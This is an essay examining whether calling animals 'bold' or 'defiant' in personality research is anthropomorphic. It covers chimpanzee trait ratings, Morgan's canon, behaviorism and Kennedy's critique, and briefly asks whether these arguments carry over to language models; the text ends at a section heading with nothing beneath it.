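# The charge of anthropomorphism against animal personality research, and whether it applies to language models

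## What animal personality research measures and what it is accused of

Animal personality researchers study lasting differences in behavior between individuals of the same species. They describe chimpanzees, dogs, birds and even sea anemones with words people ordinarily use for one another, such as "bold", "sociable" or "agreeable". Critics object that this is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human.

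The usual tool for measuring personality in apes is a questionnaire. *Developing a Comprehensive and Comparative Questionnaire for Measuring Personality in Chimpanzees* (Freeman, Brosnan and colleagues, 2013) describes how 17 staff members at a research center in Bastrop, Texas, scored the 99 chimpanzees they worked with at weekly meetings between 2006 and 2008. The form listed 41 trait words, such as "defiant" and "protective", each with a short behavioral definition. Raters scored each word from 1 (least descriptive of the chimpanzee) to 7 (most descriptive). Most raters were full-time care staff, and they had worked with the animals for between six months and 21 years. They were told to base their scores on everything they had seen of an animal rather than on one situation, and not to discuss the scores. The form came in three versions with the words in different orders, which made it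 hard for raters to copy from each other.

A number of this kind is a trait rating. A trait is a lasting behavioral tendency that varies between individuals. A keeper who gives a chimpanzee a 6 on "defiant" means that it tends to be defiant, not just that it once refused to come indoors.

Two years before the ratings, three other people had recorded the behavior of 60 of the same chimpanzees for a separate study. They watched each group for an average of 41 hours, noting every three minutes which animals were grooming, playing or sitting close together, and writing down rarer events, such as fights, as they happened. Their tallies cover what the animals did while somebody was watching, whereas a rating covers years of acquaintance and relies on the keeper's memory and judgment, as researchers intend. *Personality in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, a study that used a similar questionnaire,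 notes that raters had to go by overall impression and not by how often they thought a behavior occurred.

### From ratings to dimensions

Researchers first check whether the raters agree. Weiss, Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park*, give the usual measure, the intraclass correlation. It compares the variation in scores between one chimpanzee and the next (B) with the leftover disagreement among raters about the same chimpanzee (E). For the average of several raters the formula is

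(B − E) / B

which comes close to 1 when the raters disagree little and falls to 0 when they disagree as much as the chimpanzees differ. At Bastrop 33 of the 41 words scored above 0.50. Freeman and colleagues threw out one word, "predictable", because the ratings on it were unreliable.

That still leaves 40 scores per chimpanzee, and many of them rise and fall together. An animal that scores high on "irritable," for example, will usually score high on "moody" too. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods for reducing many correlated ratings to a few underlying dimensions. The analyst decides how many dimensions to keep, computes how strongly each word goes with each dimension (its loading, which normally lies between −1 and 1), and checks whether the dimensions are correlated. Someone then looks at the words grouped under each dimension and chooses a name for it.

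In the Bastrop data, "defiant" had a loading of 0.74 on a dimension that also included "irritable", "moody", "deceptive" and "impulsive". Freeman and colleagues named this dimension Reactivity/Undependability. "Protective" had a loading of 0.78 on another dimension, which also included "considerate" and which they named Agreeableness. The loading of "defiant" on Agreeableness was −0.03, so defiance is not simply low agreeableness, and a keeper can infer almost nothing about how protective a chimpanzee is from how defiant it is.

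Choosing the number of dimensions takes a fair amount of judgment. Three statistical criteria indicated four, five and six dimensions respectively. Freeman and colleagues chose six because three researchers who knew the animals found that version the most meaningful, but kept the sixth dimension, Methodical, only provisionally.

Once the dimensions are fixed, scoring an individual is arithmetic. At Gombe National Park in Tanzania, 18 field assistants, some of whom had followed the chimpanzees for decades, rated 128 of them on 24 items. Weiss and colleagues then computed each animal's dominance score as

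dominance = (dominant − dependent + decisive + 8) / 3

where the 8 turns the "dependent" scale around, so that a 7 counts as a 1. A chimpanzee with average ratings of 6, 2 and 5 gets 17/3, or about 5.7. The formula came from earlier studies of captive chimpanzees. When Weiss and colleagues ran a fresh factor analysis on the wild ones, some of the results were hard to read: one factor put "active" together with "predictable" and "individualistic", which is nobody's idea of a character type. The method finds dimensions in correlated scores. It cannot certify that they correspond to anything in the animal.

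Researchers name these dimensions mostly with terms from human psychology, where the standard scheme is the Big Five. *Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees* (Rawlings, Flynn and colleagues, 2020) describes neuroticism as being emotionally unstable and irritable, extraversion as active and social, openness as creative and curious, agreeableness as kind and considerate, and conscientiousness as organized and goal-directed. *The Five-Factor Model plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality* (King and Figueredo, 1997) analyzed ratings of 100 zoo chimpanzees on 43 adjectives and found six dimensions. Five resembled the human ones, and the sixth was dominance.

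King's former student Weiss (2017), in *Exploring Factor Space (and Other Adventures) with the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire*, recounts that King took 41 of the 43 adjectives from a catalogue of human Big Five terms. He chose ones that seemed applicable to chimpanzees and defined each in terms of chimpanzee behavior. He defined a "fearful" chimpanzee, for example, as one that overreacts to real or imagined threats by screaming, grimacing or running away. He could find no workable equivalent for some human terms, such as "unimaginative".

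The evidence on whether these tendencies last is mixed. Rawlings and colleagues compared ratings of 50 Bastrop chimpanzees with ratings of the same animals from about ten years earlier. The chimpanzees rated as dominant in the earlier ratings were still rated as dominant. Their rankings on the other five dimensions were only poorly or moderately stable, though the social groups and most of the raters had changed in the meantime.

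### Gods, mollusks and dogs

People criticized anthropomorphism long before anyone applied the word to animals. According to Lesher (2002), in *Xenophanes*, the Greek poet Xenophanes of Colophon, who lived in the late sixth and early fifth centuries BCE, is famous largely for attacking anthropomorphism in religion. In fragments quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that Ethiopians have snub-nosed, black gods while Thracians have blue-eyed, red-haired ones, and that horses and oxen, if they could draw, would draw gods that looked like themselves.

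In *What are Animals?*, Wynne (2007), a psychologist and critic of anthropomorphism, traces the word's history. For centuries it meant giving human qualities to God and the angels. According to the Oxford English Dictionary, the Victorian polymath George Henry Lewes was the first to extend it to animals. In *Sea-Side Studies at Ilfracombe, Tenby, the Scilly Isles, & Jersey* (1858), Lewes wrote that it was inaccurate to say mollusks had "vision", because he believed their eyes could do little more than register light. In the 1860 edition, which Wynne quotes, he wrote that we are "incessantly at fault in our tendency to anthropomorphise".

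Charles Darwin never used the word "anthropomorphism", but in *The Descent of Man* (1871) he reasoned in the way Lewes had warned against. He argued that humans have the same senses as other animals, so their basic intuitions must be the same too. He thought the gap between the mind of an ape and that of a human was immense, but a gap in degree. He credited the higher animals with jealousy, gratitude and even a sense of humor, and he saw a faint beginning of religious devotion in a dog's love for its master. His follower George Romanes made the reasoning explicit in *Animal Intelligence* (1883). Romanes argued that we know from our own case which mental states go with which outward signs, so when a dog shows the signs of affection or rage, we infer a similar state in the dog. Consistency then obliges us to do the same for an ant or a bee. He admitted that the analogy weakens as one moves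 away from humans, but he kept it because he saw no other, and he compared himself to theologians who can conceive of a divine mind only on the pattern of a human one. The theory of evolution gave him a further reason, since if bodies are continuous across species, minds ought to be as well. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Andrews, 2011) presents Lewes's complaint as a criticism of Darwin and Romanes, but Lewes made it more than ten years before either book came out.

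### Four accusations under one name

Critics today who call a trait rating anthropomorphic may be making any of four objections, and they often conflate them. Answering one objection usually does not answer the others.

Critics may mean that traits belong only to humans, in which case "defiant chimpanzee" is a mistake whatever the keepers saw. Andrews observes that anyone who calls a characteristic uniquely human should have looked for it in other species and failed to find it. In practice, critics assume a characteristic is unique to humans before anyone has gathered evidence, then use that assumption to argue against doing the research. They have reserved traits such as confidence and timidity for humans in this way. J. S. Kennedy, a prominent critic, adds feeling, purpose and even cognition, and Andrews thinks the disagreement over which characteristics are uniquely human suggests a problem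 with the charge. She also rejects the view that we should deny animals a characteristic until somebody proves they have it, because missing evidence justifies only saying that we don't know. Animals' lack of language can't settle the matter in advance either, since psychologists readily attribute beliefs and desires to one-year-old infants.

This seems right, but it only shifts the burden of proof and does not show that any chimpanzee is timid. Part of the dispute is about what "personality" means. Adolphs and Xu (2024), in *Which animals have personality?*, point out that definitions for animals usually mention only lasting differences in behavior, while human personality also includes feelings and thoughts. They would reserve the word for animals whose behavior gives grounds for inferring a fairly rich psychology, which on present evidence includes monkeys and dogs but not sea anemones.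 A critic can therefore reasonably set a strict standard for the word, but researchers still have to study species to find out which ones meet it.

Other critics accept that a chimpanzee could be defiant but doubt that this one is, because a simpler explanation is available. If it stays outside when the keeper calls, it may only have learned that holding out brings a banana. The classic statement of this worry is C. Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule against invoking a higher mental faculty where a lower one will do. Answering it requires a situation in which the two explanations predict different behavior, such as one where refusing has never brought a reward, rather than general arguments about animal minds. Andrews adds that anyone who thinks learned associations account for everything animals do would have to show this for one kind of behavior after another. The objection applies only if the keeper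 meant that the chimpanzee has an attitude toward being told what to do. If "defiant" describes just a lasting tendency to hold out, the description is still correct when the tendency is a learned habit.

Wynne's main complaint is that everyday psychological words explain nothing. He calls the belief that naming something explains it the nominalist fallacy. For example, we might say that a chimpanzee hit its neighbor because it is aggressive, when we know it is aggressive because it hits its neighbors. To avoid this circular reasoning, a defender has to show that the word helps predict what the animal will do in other situations, or that the trait has a cause that can be identified independently of the behavior.

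The Bastrop records offer some support. Chimpanzees with high Dominance ratings made more threatening displays (a correlation of 0.43) and behaved less submissively (−0.28), and those with high Extraversion ratings played more (0.52). These correlations are moderate; 0.43 accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in displaying. Some results did not fit, such as a link between Openness and submissive behavior that earlier studies had not found. The observers also made their records before the keepers made their ratings, so a long-serving keeper could have been remembering the same period that the observers had recorded. Adolphs and Xu defend words like "extraversion" because they predict behavior far more efficiently than a description of the nervous system would, but even successful prediction would not satisfy someone who wants to know the mechanism.

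Finally, the ratings may reflect the rater's own mind. A keeper might project their own traits or beliefs onto the animal. Or the keeper might hold what psychologists call an implicit personality theory, a set of beliefs about which traits go together. If keepers believe that curious individuals are playful, a high score on "curious" will raise the score on "playful", and the factor analysis will produce a dimension that exists only in the keepers' minds. The history of the questionnaire makes this objection harder to dismiss, since King used human Big Five terms and found something like the human Big Five. Weiss, who rejects the charge, complains that reviewers have used it as a "bludgeon".

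The accusation of projection could be true even if chimpanzees have personalities as rich as ours, because the questionnaire could still fail to measure them. Answering it therefore requires evidence about the raters. Agreement among keepers is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who share a culture probably share beliefs about which traits go together. Comparing the ratings with behavior that someone else recorded provides better evidence, as do direct tests for projection.

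### Language models

People now use trait words for language models as well. A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Developers train it on an enormous amount of mostly human writing, gradually adjusting billions of internal numbers so that its predictions improve. That writing is full of timid and defiant characters, real and fictional, and of people describing one another in those terms, so a program that predicts it well must learn a good deal about how timid people talk.

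After this training, the program can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Developers then usually train it further to act as an assistant. They give it examples of good replies, have people or other programs score its answers, and adjust it toward the answers that score well. The user then talks to a persona, a character that the model produces in text. The model maintains this persona fairly steadily, though it can often take on another if the user asks.

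A chimpanzee shares much of its body and brain with its human keeper, and an ancestor that Weiss and colleagues place six to eight million years back, but it has never read a description of defiance. A language model shares no ancestor with humans, but it learned from human writing, including the words for traits, and it can fill in the questionnaire about itself. The accusations and the replies to them were developed for animals, and it is an open question which of them still hold, and in what form, when someone calls a language model agreeable.

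## Morgan's canon and what it forbids

Critics who object that a simpler explanation is available usually appeal to Morgan's canon. The rule is named after Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936), a British zoologist who helped found comparative psychology, the study of how minds and behavior differ between species. He wrote in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894) that we may never interpret an action as "the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the exercise of one that "stands lower in the psychological scale". By a faculty he meant a mental ability, such as reasoning or learning from experience.

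In the second edition, of 1903, Morgan added that researchers may explain a particular action by a higher process if they already have independent evidence that the process occurs in that animal. For example, if a chimpanzee has shown in one experiment that it can plan ahead, a researcher may explain something else it does by planning, even if trial and error would also account for it. So the canon mainly restricts crediting an animal with an ability for the first time.

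### Tony and the latch

Morgan's best-known example is his fox terrier, Tony. When Tony wanted to go out into the road, he lifted the latch of the gate with his head and waited for the gate to swing open. Morgan had watched the habit develop and did not believe that Tony understood how the latch worked, although anyone passing by would have thought so.

The gate had vertical iron bars five or six inches apart and stood between low walls topped with similar railings. The latch was about a foot above the top of the wall, and once it was lifted, the gate swung open under its own weight. At first, when Tony came out of the front door, he ran up and down the wall for three or four minutes, pushing his head between the bars in different places and gazing at the road. He took no special interest in the gate, though he had gone through it many times and had often had the chance to see Morgan lift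 the latch. Eventually he happened to put his head out under the latch, and his head lifted it. He pulled back and had started looking out somewhere else when he noticed the gate moving, and he ran out.

From then on Morgan waited for Tony to open the gate himself. Tony tried the wrong gaps less and less often, but he took nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings to learn to go straight to the right one. Morgan concluded that Tony had learned from a lucky accident and never had any idea why looking out at that spot led to walking out into the road.

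The canon usually gets the credit for this conclusion, but I doubt it deserves much.

Morgan's canon would have favored trial and error even if observers had seen only Tony's finished trick and not how he learned it. The three weeks of mistakes are the convincing evidence, because a dog that understood what the latch did would have had little reason to keep trying the other gaps.

Morgan's later experiments with a rubber ball show this more clearly. He threw the ball into a corner so that it bounced off the left-hand wall, and within four days Tony had learned to cut across and meet it. On the fifth day Morgan bounced it off the right-hand wall. Tony took his usual short cut to the left and needed eleven minutes to find the ball. The higher explanation, that Tony understood how balls rebound, predicts that he would have gone the other way. The lower explanation, that he had learned a particular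 route, predicts what he did.

### From a discipline to a ban

Morgan, like Romanes, thought we have to use the human mind to understand animals, since our own mind is the only one we know directly. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, calls this kind of inference the self-to-other problem.

To show how the inference can go wrong, Morgan imagined a thinking chronometer trying to work out what was inside other timepieces. Knowing only its own works, it would assume that they all had a mainspring, and it would be wrong about a kitchen clock that ran on weights. He thought the inference was fairly safe for other vertebrates, whose brains are built much like ours, but he declined to draw firm conclusions about insects. He also wanted psychologists to study their own minds systematically, because people who claim simply to observe animals are interpreting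 them by human standards without noticing.

Even Morgan's lower explanation of Tony's behavior is a mental one, in which Tony wanted to get into the road and learned from experience where to put his head. According to *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), Morgan later marveled at a digger wasp that used a pebble as a hammer, which suggests that he wasn't trying to rid zoology of minds.

Morgan had been more skeptical when he was younger. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds*, describe an 1886 article in which he proposed that scientists study animals' habits and not their motives. He criticized a report, cited by Romanes, of an orangutan that untied three knots in a rope too short to reach a key. The witness wrote that the animal recognized the obstacle. Morgan replied that the untying was a fact, but the recognition was an inference that another witness might not have made.

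By 1894 Morgan believed that a science of animal minds was possible, but historians disagree about why he introduced the canon. Alan Costall, in his 1993 paper "How Lloyd Morgan's Canon Backfired", sees Morgan's 1894 book as a concession to Romanes and the canon as a way to make Romanes's human-centered method more rigorous. Gregory Radick traces the canon to Morgan's belief that higher thought requires language. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich connect it with Morgan's turn to experiments on how behavior develops, an explanation that fits the story of Tony well.

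Later psychologists used the canon very differently. Morgan's work helped inspire the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in the 1890s shut hungry cats in small wooden cages that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. The cats clawed around until they made the right movement by accident, and over many trials they stopped making the useless ones. Behaviorists, who held that psychology should deal only with observable behavior, then claimed Morgan as a forefather. Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* quotes a 1943 textbook by C. R. Griffith that presents the canon as advice to explain behavior by the situation, the behavior itself and bodily mechanisms, without needing to bring in a mind.

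Fitzpatrick calls this version the Prohibitive Canon. "Higher" now meant "mental" and "lower" meant "not mental", so no evidence could justify a higher explanation. It also assumes that only humans have mental processes, an assumption Andrews objects to. Kimler (2000), in *Reading Morgan's Canon*, notes that the canon was praised for making psychology a hard science and blamed for limiting what scientists could ask. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, thinks it may be the most misrepresented statement in the history of the field.

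### Why prefer the lower explanation?

Few researchers now defend a complete ban. The versions in use are weaker, and Fitzpatrick distinguishes two that are easy to confuse. The Conservative Canon tells a researcher whose data fit both a higher and a lower explanation to accept the lower one. The Restraining Canon requires only that the researcher not accept the higher one, and allows the question to stay open. Morgan himself alternated between the two.

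The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued that simpler processes can explain the experiments that supposedly show metacognition (awareness of one's own mental states) in animals. He concludes, at least provisionally, that animals lack it. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism" because thinking of a simpler explanation doesn't provide evidence for it.

People most often justify the canon on the grounds that simpler explanations are better, but Morgan thought the higher explanation was usually the simpler one. It is easier to suppose that a dog reasons as we do than to reconstruct the weeks of accidents through which it learned. He argued that a simpler explanation can still be false. A sudden crack in the earth's crust would explain the Colorado canyon more simply than ages of erosion, but it is not how the canyon formed. Fitzpatrick adds that simplicity can be measured in several ways.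 An explanation by learned association uses a less sophisticated process, but it may require more assumptions about the animal's past. Simplicity can also be measured by counting evolutionary changes, which can give yet another answer for species closely related to humans.

Sober (2009), in *Parsimony and models of animal minds*, examines the matter through model selection theory, the part of statistics that deals with choosing between models of different complexity. Adding adjustable numbers, or parameters, lets a model fit existing data more closely, but some of what it fits will be noise, and its predictions about new data suffer. One standard score, devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, corrects for this (in one of its equivalent forms) as follows:

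score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the data with its parameters set to their best-fitting values, and higher is better. When two models fit equally well, the one with fewer parameters ranks higher. Sober points out that the canon is instead a preference about kinds of parameters. If two models fit equally well, it favors one in which an ape has beliefs about food over one in which the ape has beliefs about another ape's beliefs. Akaike's penalty depends only on the number of parameters, so it supports the canon only when the higher explanation needs more of them.

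Morgan justified his canon by appealing to evolution. He described three ways a dog's mind might compare with a person's. The dog might have our lower faculties in full but lack the highest, or have all our faculties in a uniformly weaker form. Or each faculty might vary separately, so that the dog surpasses us in one, falls short in another and lacks a third. Morgan thought natural selection made this last possibility the most likely, since different ways of life reward different abilities. An animal might therefore never have evolved a particular higher faculty, so we should not assume it has one without good reason.

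Philosophers have mostly considered this argument a failure. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, think it is stronger than that once we recognize Morgan's assumptions that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty is enough to open gates, a higher faculty useful only for opening gates would bring no new advantage and would not have evolved. Seeing a dog open a gate therefore gives us no reason to credit it with the higher faculty.

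Clatterbuck and Sober explain the argument without endorsing it. Its second assumption is open to doubt, because an ability might arise as a by-product of something else. Even if both assumptions hold, the dog might need the higher faculty for another task and also use it to open gates. The argument is a reason not to infer reasoning from gate-opening, but it does not show that dogs cannot reason.

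In a related defense, the psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggests preferring processes that we already know are widespread among animals, such as simple conditioning. This is sometimes sensible, and Fitzpatrick agrees that a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for metacognition. But metacognition is more likely in a chimpanzee, because humans have it and are among the chimpanzee's closest living relatives. A rule that favors the lower explanation for every species ignores that difference.

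The remaining argument for the canon is that it corrects for bias. People do overestimate animals, and the standard example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to his questioners' slight, unconscious movements. Defenders of the canon say it forces researchers to work harder before they credit an animal with an impressive ability. Fitzpatrick asks why researchers shouldn't have to work just as hard before they settle on a simpler explanation. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed without direct evidence that conditioning explained all animal behavior, and they needed the same pressure to support their claims.

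The bias argument also supports the canon less than its defenders want. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos too heavy, we should subtract two kilos, not record the lowest weight that seems possible. The canon includes no estimate of how much people overrate animals, or of whether trained researchers still overrate them by the same amount.

### Following the evidence instead

Fitzpatrick reports that Sober's remedy is "empiricism", and turns this into a rule he calls Evidentialism. Under this rule, researchers should not endorse an explanation by one cognitive process unless the evidence gives them reason to prefer it to an explanation by another, whether higher or lower. This evidence includes the animal's behavior, its nervous system, its way of life and the abilities of its close relatives.

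Fitzpatrick's example of a discovery the canon could have prevented is Karl von Frisch's work on honeybees. Von Frisch suspected that bees tell each other where food is by dancing, but he took decades to establish it. Throughout that time, a lower explanation was available, that bees simply follow the scent of foragers returning to the hive. Fitzpatrick suspects that the dance language might have gone undiscovered if von Frisch had accepted the lowest explanation at the start. A defender could reply that Morgan never told anyone to stop investigating, and that von Frisch could have continued his work under the Restraining Canon. The example is a stronger objection to the Conservative version.

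Another possible objection is that a rule to follow the evidence is too obvious to be useful, since it doesn't tell a researcher which explanation to test first. Dacey, in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, describes a rival proposal that would choose a default explanation case by case, based on what scientists know about the species. Dacey prefers Evidentialism, which has no default explanation. That seems better for interpreting results, though it is still just as valuable to ask, as Morgan did, how else an animal could have done something. Working scientists also don't seem to hold the crude view that philosophers attack. Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues, in *Morgan’s canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today*, surveyed over 200 comparative psychologists, who did not appear to treat the canon as a rule about associative versus cognitive explanations.

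### What counts as higher?

Applying Morgan's canon requires knowing which of two explanations is higher. Morgan meant his scale to reflect the order in which mental processes evolved, but by his own account species diverged and their faculties varied separately, so no single scale can rank every ability of every animal. Modern writers more often rank processes by sophistication, with reflexes at the bottom, then simple learning, then reasoning about means and ends, and thinking about one's own or others' thoughts at the top. Fitzpatrick believes this ranking doesn't need an evolutionary scale.

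The philosopher L. T. Hobhouse showed how hard it is to say where reasoning begins. We say that a horse that learns to lift a latch has merely found out what works, but that a man who explains to a child how the latch comes out of its catch is reasoning. A physicist might object that the man knows nothing about the latch unless he sees that it is a lever, and a metaphysician might find the physicist's understanding just as shallow. Morgan replied that the line between horse and man is not arbitrary, because horses show no analysis of any grade. By analysis he meant separating a relation, such as the one between latch and catch, from the particular things it connects.

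The two men also disagreed about a dog that chased a rabbit along a curved shrubbery nearly every morning and always lost it down a drain at the end. One day the dog ran straight to the drain and caught the rabbit as it arrived. Andrew Wilson, who reported this, thought the dog had worked out that the chord of a circle is shorter than its arc. Morgan thought the sight of the rabbit had come to suggest the drain. Hobhouse objected that the dog was after the rabbit, so it had to expect the rabbit to run to the drain, which sounds a lot like a judgment. Morgan replied that he had meant this expectation by association. If a lower explanation can include an expectation about where a rabbit will be in a minute's time, it is no longer clear what makes it lower.

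Associative learning may not even be simple. The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues that standard models of it fail to explain the results of ordinary conditioning experiments. He thinks those results require much richer information processing. Fitzpatrick complains that researchers rarely examined such models closely because they treated association as the default explanation.

### Is "bold" a higher faculty?

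Suppose a keeper puts a different unfamiliar object into a monkey's enclosure on each of five days, and the monkey goes straight up to it every time. The keeper calls the monkey bold. Someone who has read Morgan will ask what else could explain the approaches.

If the keeper always brought the objects just before the morning feed, the monkey may have been hungry and looking for breakfast. The keeper could test this by bringing a sixth object after a meal and seeing whether the monkey hangs back. Watching the other monkeys also helps, because hunger alone can't explain why this one reaches the object first when the whole group has gone equally long without food.

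A monkey that gets a new toy every week may have stopped being wary of toys through habituation, the gradual weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. If its wariness wore off during the five tests, the first approach should have been slow and the later ones faster. If the first was already fast, the keeper needs to test the monkey with a kind of novelty it has never met, such as an unfamiliar room or a strange sound. Boldness should carry over to these much further than habituation to toys.

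Another possibility is that new objects have brought the monkey food in the past. If so, it should slow down after a run of objects that contain nothing. A better test would compare monkeys with the same recorded history of objects and rewards. If they still differ, and rank in the same order when retested months later, past rewards do not explain the difference.

None of these tests depends on deciding which explanation is lower, and not all of the explanations rule out boldness. Hunger is temporary, so if it explains why an animal approaches new things, the approaches aren't evidence of a trait. But a lasting readiness to approach new things is still boldness, even if the animal learned it because new things usually turned out well.

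Boldness, in that sense, is probably not a faculty. A faculty is an ability that an animal has or lacks, while a trait is how readily the animal does something compared with others of its kind. Two terriers could both learn to open a gate by trial and error, and one could be far more persistent. Calling that terrier persistent doesn't credit it with more intelligence than the other, so the canon gives no reason to object.

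The trait may even be the simpler explanation. If researchers timed 50 monkeys on 12 tests of novelty, describing each monkey by a separate habit for each test would take 600 numbers. Giving each monkey one boldness score, and each test one loading to show how strongly boldness affects it, would take 62. The shorter description would fit the data less closely, but if monkeys that are quick on one test tend to be quick on the others, it should predict new results better. Sober argues more generally that model selection helps explain why unifying many observations is a virtue in a theory. Wynne's complaint about naming and explaining still applies, because the single score would not explain what makes a monkey quick.

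Morgan allowed that farmers, gamekeepers and kennel keepers could get by with a rough interpretation of animals as if they were people, although he thought it inadequate for science. A keeper needs to know, for example, which monkey will come forward and which will hang back, and can know this without a theory of what goes on in the monkey's mind.

Some trait words do imply such a theory. The Bastrop questionnaire included "deceptive", and a keeper who gives a chimpanzee a 6 on it may mean that the chimpanzee intends others to believe something false, which is clearly a high-level mental process. If the keeper means only that the chimpanzee often takes food when its companions are looking away, the score only summarizes behavior, and the canon doesn't forbid it. To establish the stronger claim, researchers would have to vary what a companion can see, check whether the chimpanzee changes its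 behavior to match, and rule out that it had simply learned which situations end in a fight.

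## The behaviorist case and the "new anthropomorphism"

Morgan wanted researchers to be careful about which mental abilities they credited to animals, but the behaviorists who came after him wanted them to leave animals' minds out of science altogether. The behaviorists' reasons don't depend on ranking abilities as higher or lower.

### Watson and Tinbergen

When the American psychologist John B. Watson launched behaviorism, most psychologists studied consciousness through introspection, reporting on their own sensations and feelings. They valued animal experiments only for clues about conscious states. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, wrote that this put him in an awkward position, because he felt obliged to say something about an animal's experience even after he had worked out what it could sense and how it learned. If it had no eyes and no taste buds, he had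 to reason that its stream of consciousness contained no colors or sweetness and must consist largely of warmth, touch and bodily sensations. Then he would add "if it has any consciousness", so that nobody could call him anthropomorphic.

Watson thought this was absurd because the last step makes no difference. Whether or not we assume that an animal is conscious, the questions about its behavior stay the same, and so do the experiments that would answer them. For example, we would still have to run an experiment to find out whether a rat learns a task faster by practicing five times a day than once a day.

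He also thought introspection had no way of settling disagreements. Physicists who fail to reproduce a result suspect the apparatus, but when a psychologist found fewer degrees of attention than a colleague had, the colleague could say that the psychologist was bad at introspecting. The problem is worse with animals, which give no introspective reports at all.

Watson applied his behaviorism to people as well as animals. He had studied wild birds on the Tortugas islands, rearing some of the young himself to separate inherited behavior from habit, and he said he would study an educated European in the same general way, although it would take him several lifetimes. So a critic who thinks that people have minds and chimpanzees don't can't cite Watson in support.

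Ethologists, the behaviorists' main rivals, agreed with them about animal minds. Ethologists study what animals do of their own accord in their natural habitats, whereas behaviorists mostly worked with a few species in laboratories. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, wrote in a passage Wynne quotes from *The Study of Instinct* (1951) that nobody can observe subjective phenomena in animals objectively, so it is "idle either to claim or to deny their existence". This agnosticism rules out confidently denying subjective phenomena in animals as firmly as it rules out confidently attributing them. Tinbergen admitted in 1959 that the view was narrow, but he considered science a limited occupation and only one way of meeting nature.

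This is a strong argument against describing what an animal's life feels like. It is weaker against claims about what an animal knows or wants, because some of those claims change what we should expect it to do. It hardly applies to a trait rating, unless the keeper means it as a report of the animal's feelings. Watson said the goal of psychology was to predict and control behavior, and a boldness score that helps predict behavior serves that goal.

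### Kennedy's unconscious anthropomorphism

J. S. Kennedy, of the University of London, believed that the behaviorists had nearly eliminated open anthropomorphism, but that another kind had replaced it. In *The New Anthropomorphism* (1992), Kennedy argued that the new kind is harder to avoid because scientists don't intend it and mostly don't notice it. Researchers who would firmly reject anthropomorphism if asked still slip into it from time to time.

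Kennedy used "anthropomorphism" to mean ascribing human mental experiences, including feelings, purposes and thoughts, to animals. We are directly aware of these experiences only in ourselves, so he thought it unwarranted to assume that any other species has them.

Kennedy also called anthropomorphism a disease that scientists can bring under control but perhaps never cure. He thought it was probably programmed into us genetically as well as "inoculated" by our culture. Marc Bekoff, a University of Colorado biologist who defends careful anthropomorphism, quotes him in a letter to a journal, *Anthropomorphism and animal welfare revisited* (1993). Bekoff objected that Kennedy had no data on the genetics, though he demanded hard data from everyone else.

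Bekoff is right about that, but Kennedy's argument doesn't depend on the genetics. It requires only a tendency that is common and hard to notice, and there is some evidence for one. Karlsson (2012), in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, cites psychological studies in which people commonly anthropomorphized both natural and artificial things, though some did so much more than others. But the tendency doesn't show that any particular attribution is false, because people who have it can also make correct attributions.

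Kennedy's book consists largely of essays on nineteen scientific concepts that, in his view, most people did not recognize as anthropomorphic. Scientists had already abandoned some, such as the idea that apes had learned grammatical language. Others were still in everyday use, including goal-directedness, cognition and suffering.

The word "warning" illustrates how Kennedy thought the vocabulary misleads. If a monkey sees a leopard and shakes a branch, and its companions run for cover, zoologists will say that it warned them. Among people a warning is intentional by definition, so Kennedy argued that using the word assumes the monkey meant to alert the others. An observer can establish what the branch-shaking achieves, but Kennedy agreed with Pamela Asquith that nobody can test what an animal intends.

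That seems too strong. If the monkey shook branches only when it had company, and stopped once the others had looked at the leopard, that would be some evidence that it was trying to alert them. It would be evidence against this if the monkey kept shaking regardless. Kennedy could reply that natural selection or habit might produce the same pattern, and he might be right, but the two sides would then be having an ordinary scientific argument about which explanation fits the observations better.

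His complaint does apply to some trait words besides "deceptive". Calling a person "protective" or "considerate" implies that they mean well by somebody. The behavioral definitions on the Bastrop form help, but keepers who have always used these words about people may find it hard to stick to the definitions.

Kennedy did allow "mock anthropomorphism", his term for pretending, for the sake of argument, that an animal thinks or feels as we do. He considered it very valuable for generating hypotheses about what a behavior is for. For example, a zoologist might ask what a gull "wants" when it dives at an intruder, and guess that it wants its chicks to survive. The word "wants" is harmless shorthand if the zoologist can restate the guess without it and lose nothing, as in "gulls that dived at intruders left more surviving offspring, so the habit spread". But if the zoologist cites the gull's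 wish as the cause of the dive, they are really attributing a wish to the gull, and that claim needs its own evidence.

Kennedy illustrated the difference with a heat-seeking missile. Engineers build the missile for a purpose, and it moves as if it had one, but it has no purpose of its own. Likewise, he argued, evolution explains why a behavior exists, but we need a separate explanation of what triggers it in a particular animal at a particular time. Confusing the two can waste a lot of research effort. Knowing that a gull dives to protect its chicks, for example, does not help researchers find the nerves that make it dive. Kennedy held unintended anthropomorphism partly responsible for the failure of early hopes of connecting nerve cell activity with the behavior of whole animals.

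Karlsson thinks that Kennedy concludes too much from the missile example. The missile shows that something can look purposeful without having purposes, but this doesn't mean that animals lack them, since people also look purposeful and do have purposes. Karlsson also contrasts Kennedy with Eileen Crist, who wrote *Images of Animals* (1999). Kennedy wanted to describe behavior in technical language that doesn't refer to an inner life. Crist replies that technical language isn't neutral either, because it leads readers to picture the animal as a machine.

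### Wynne's argument, premise by premise

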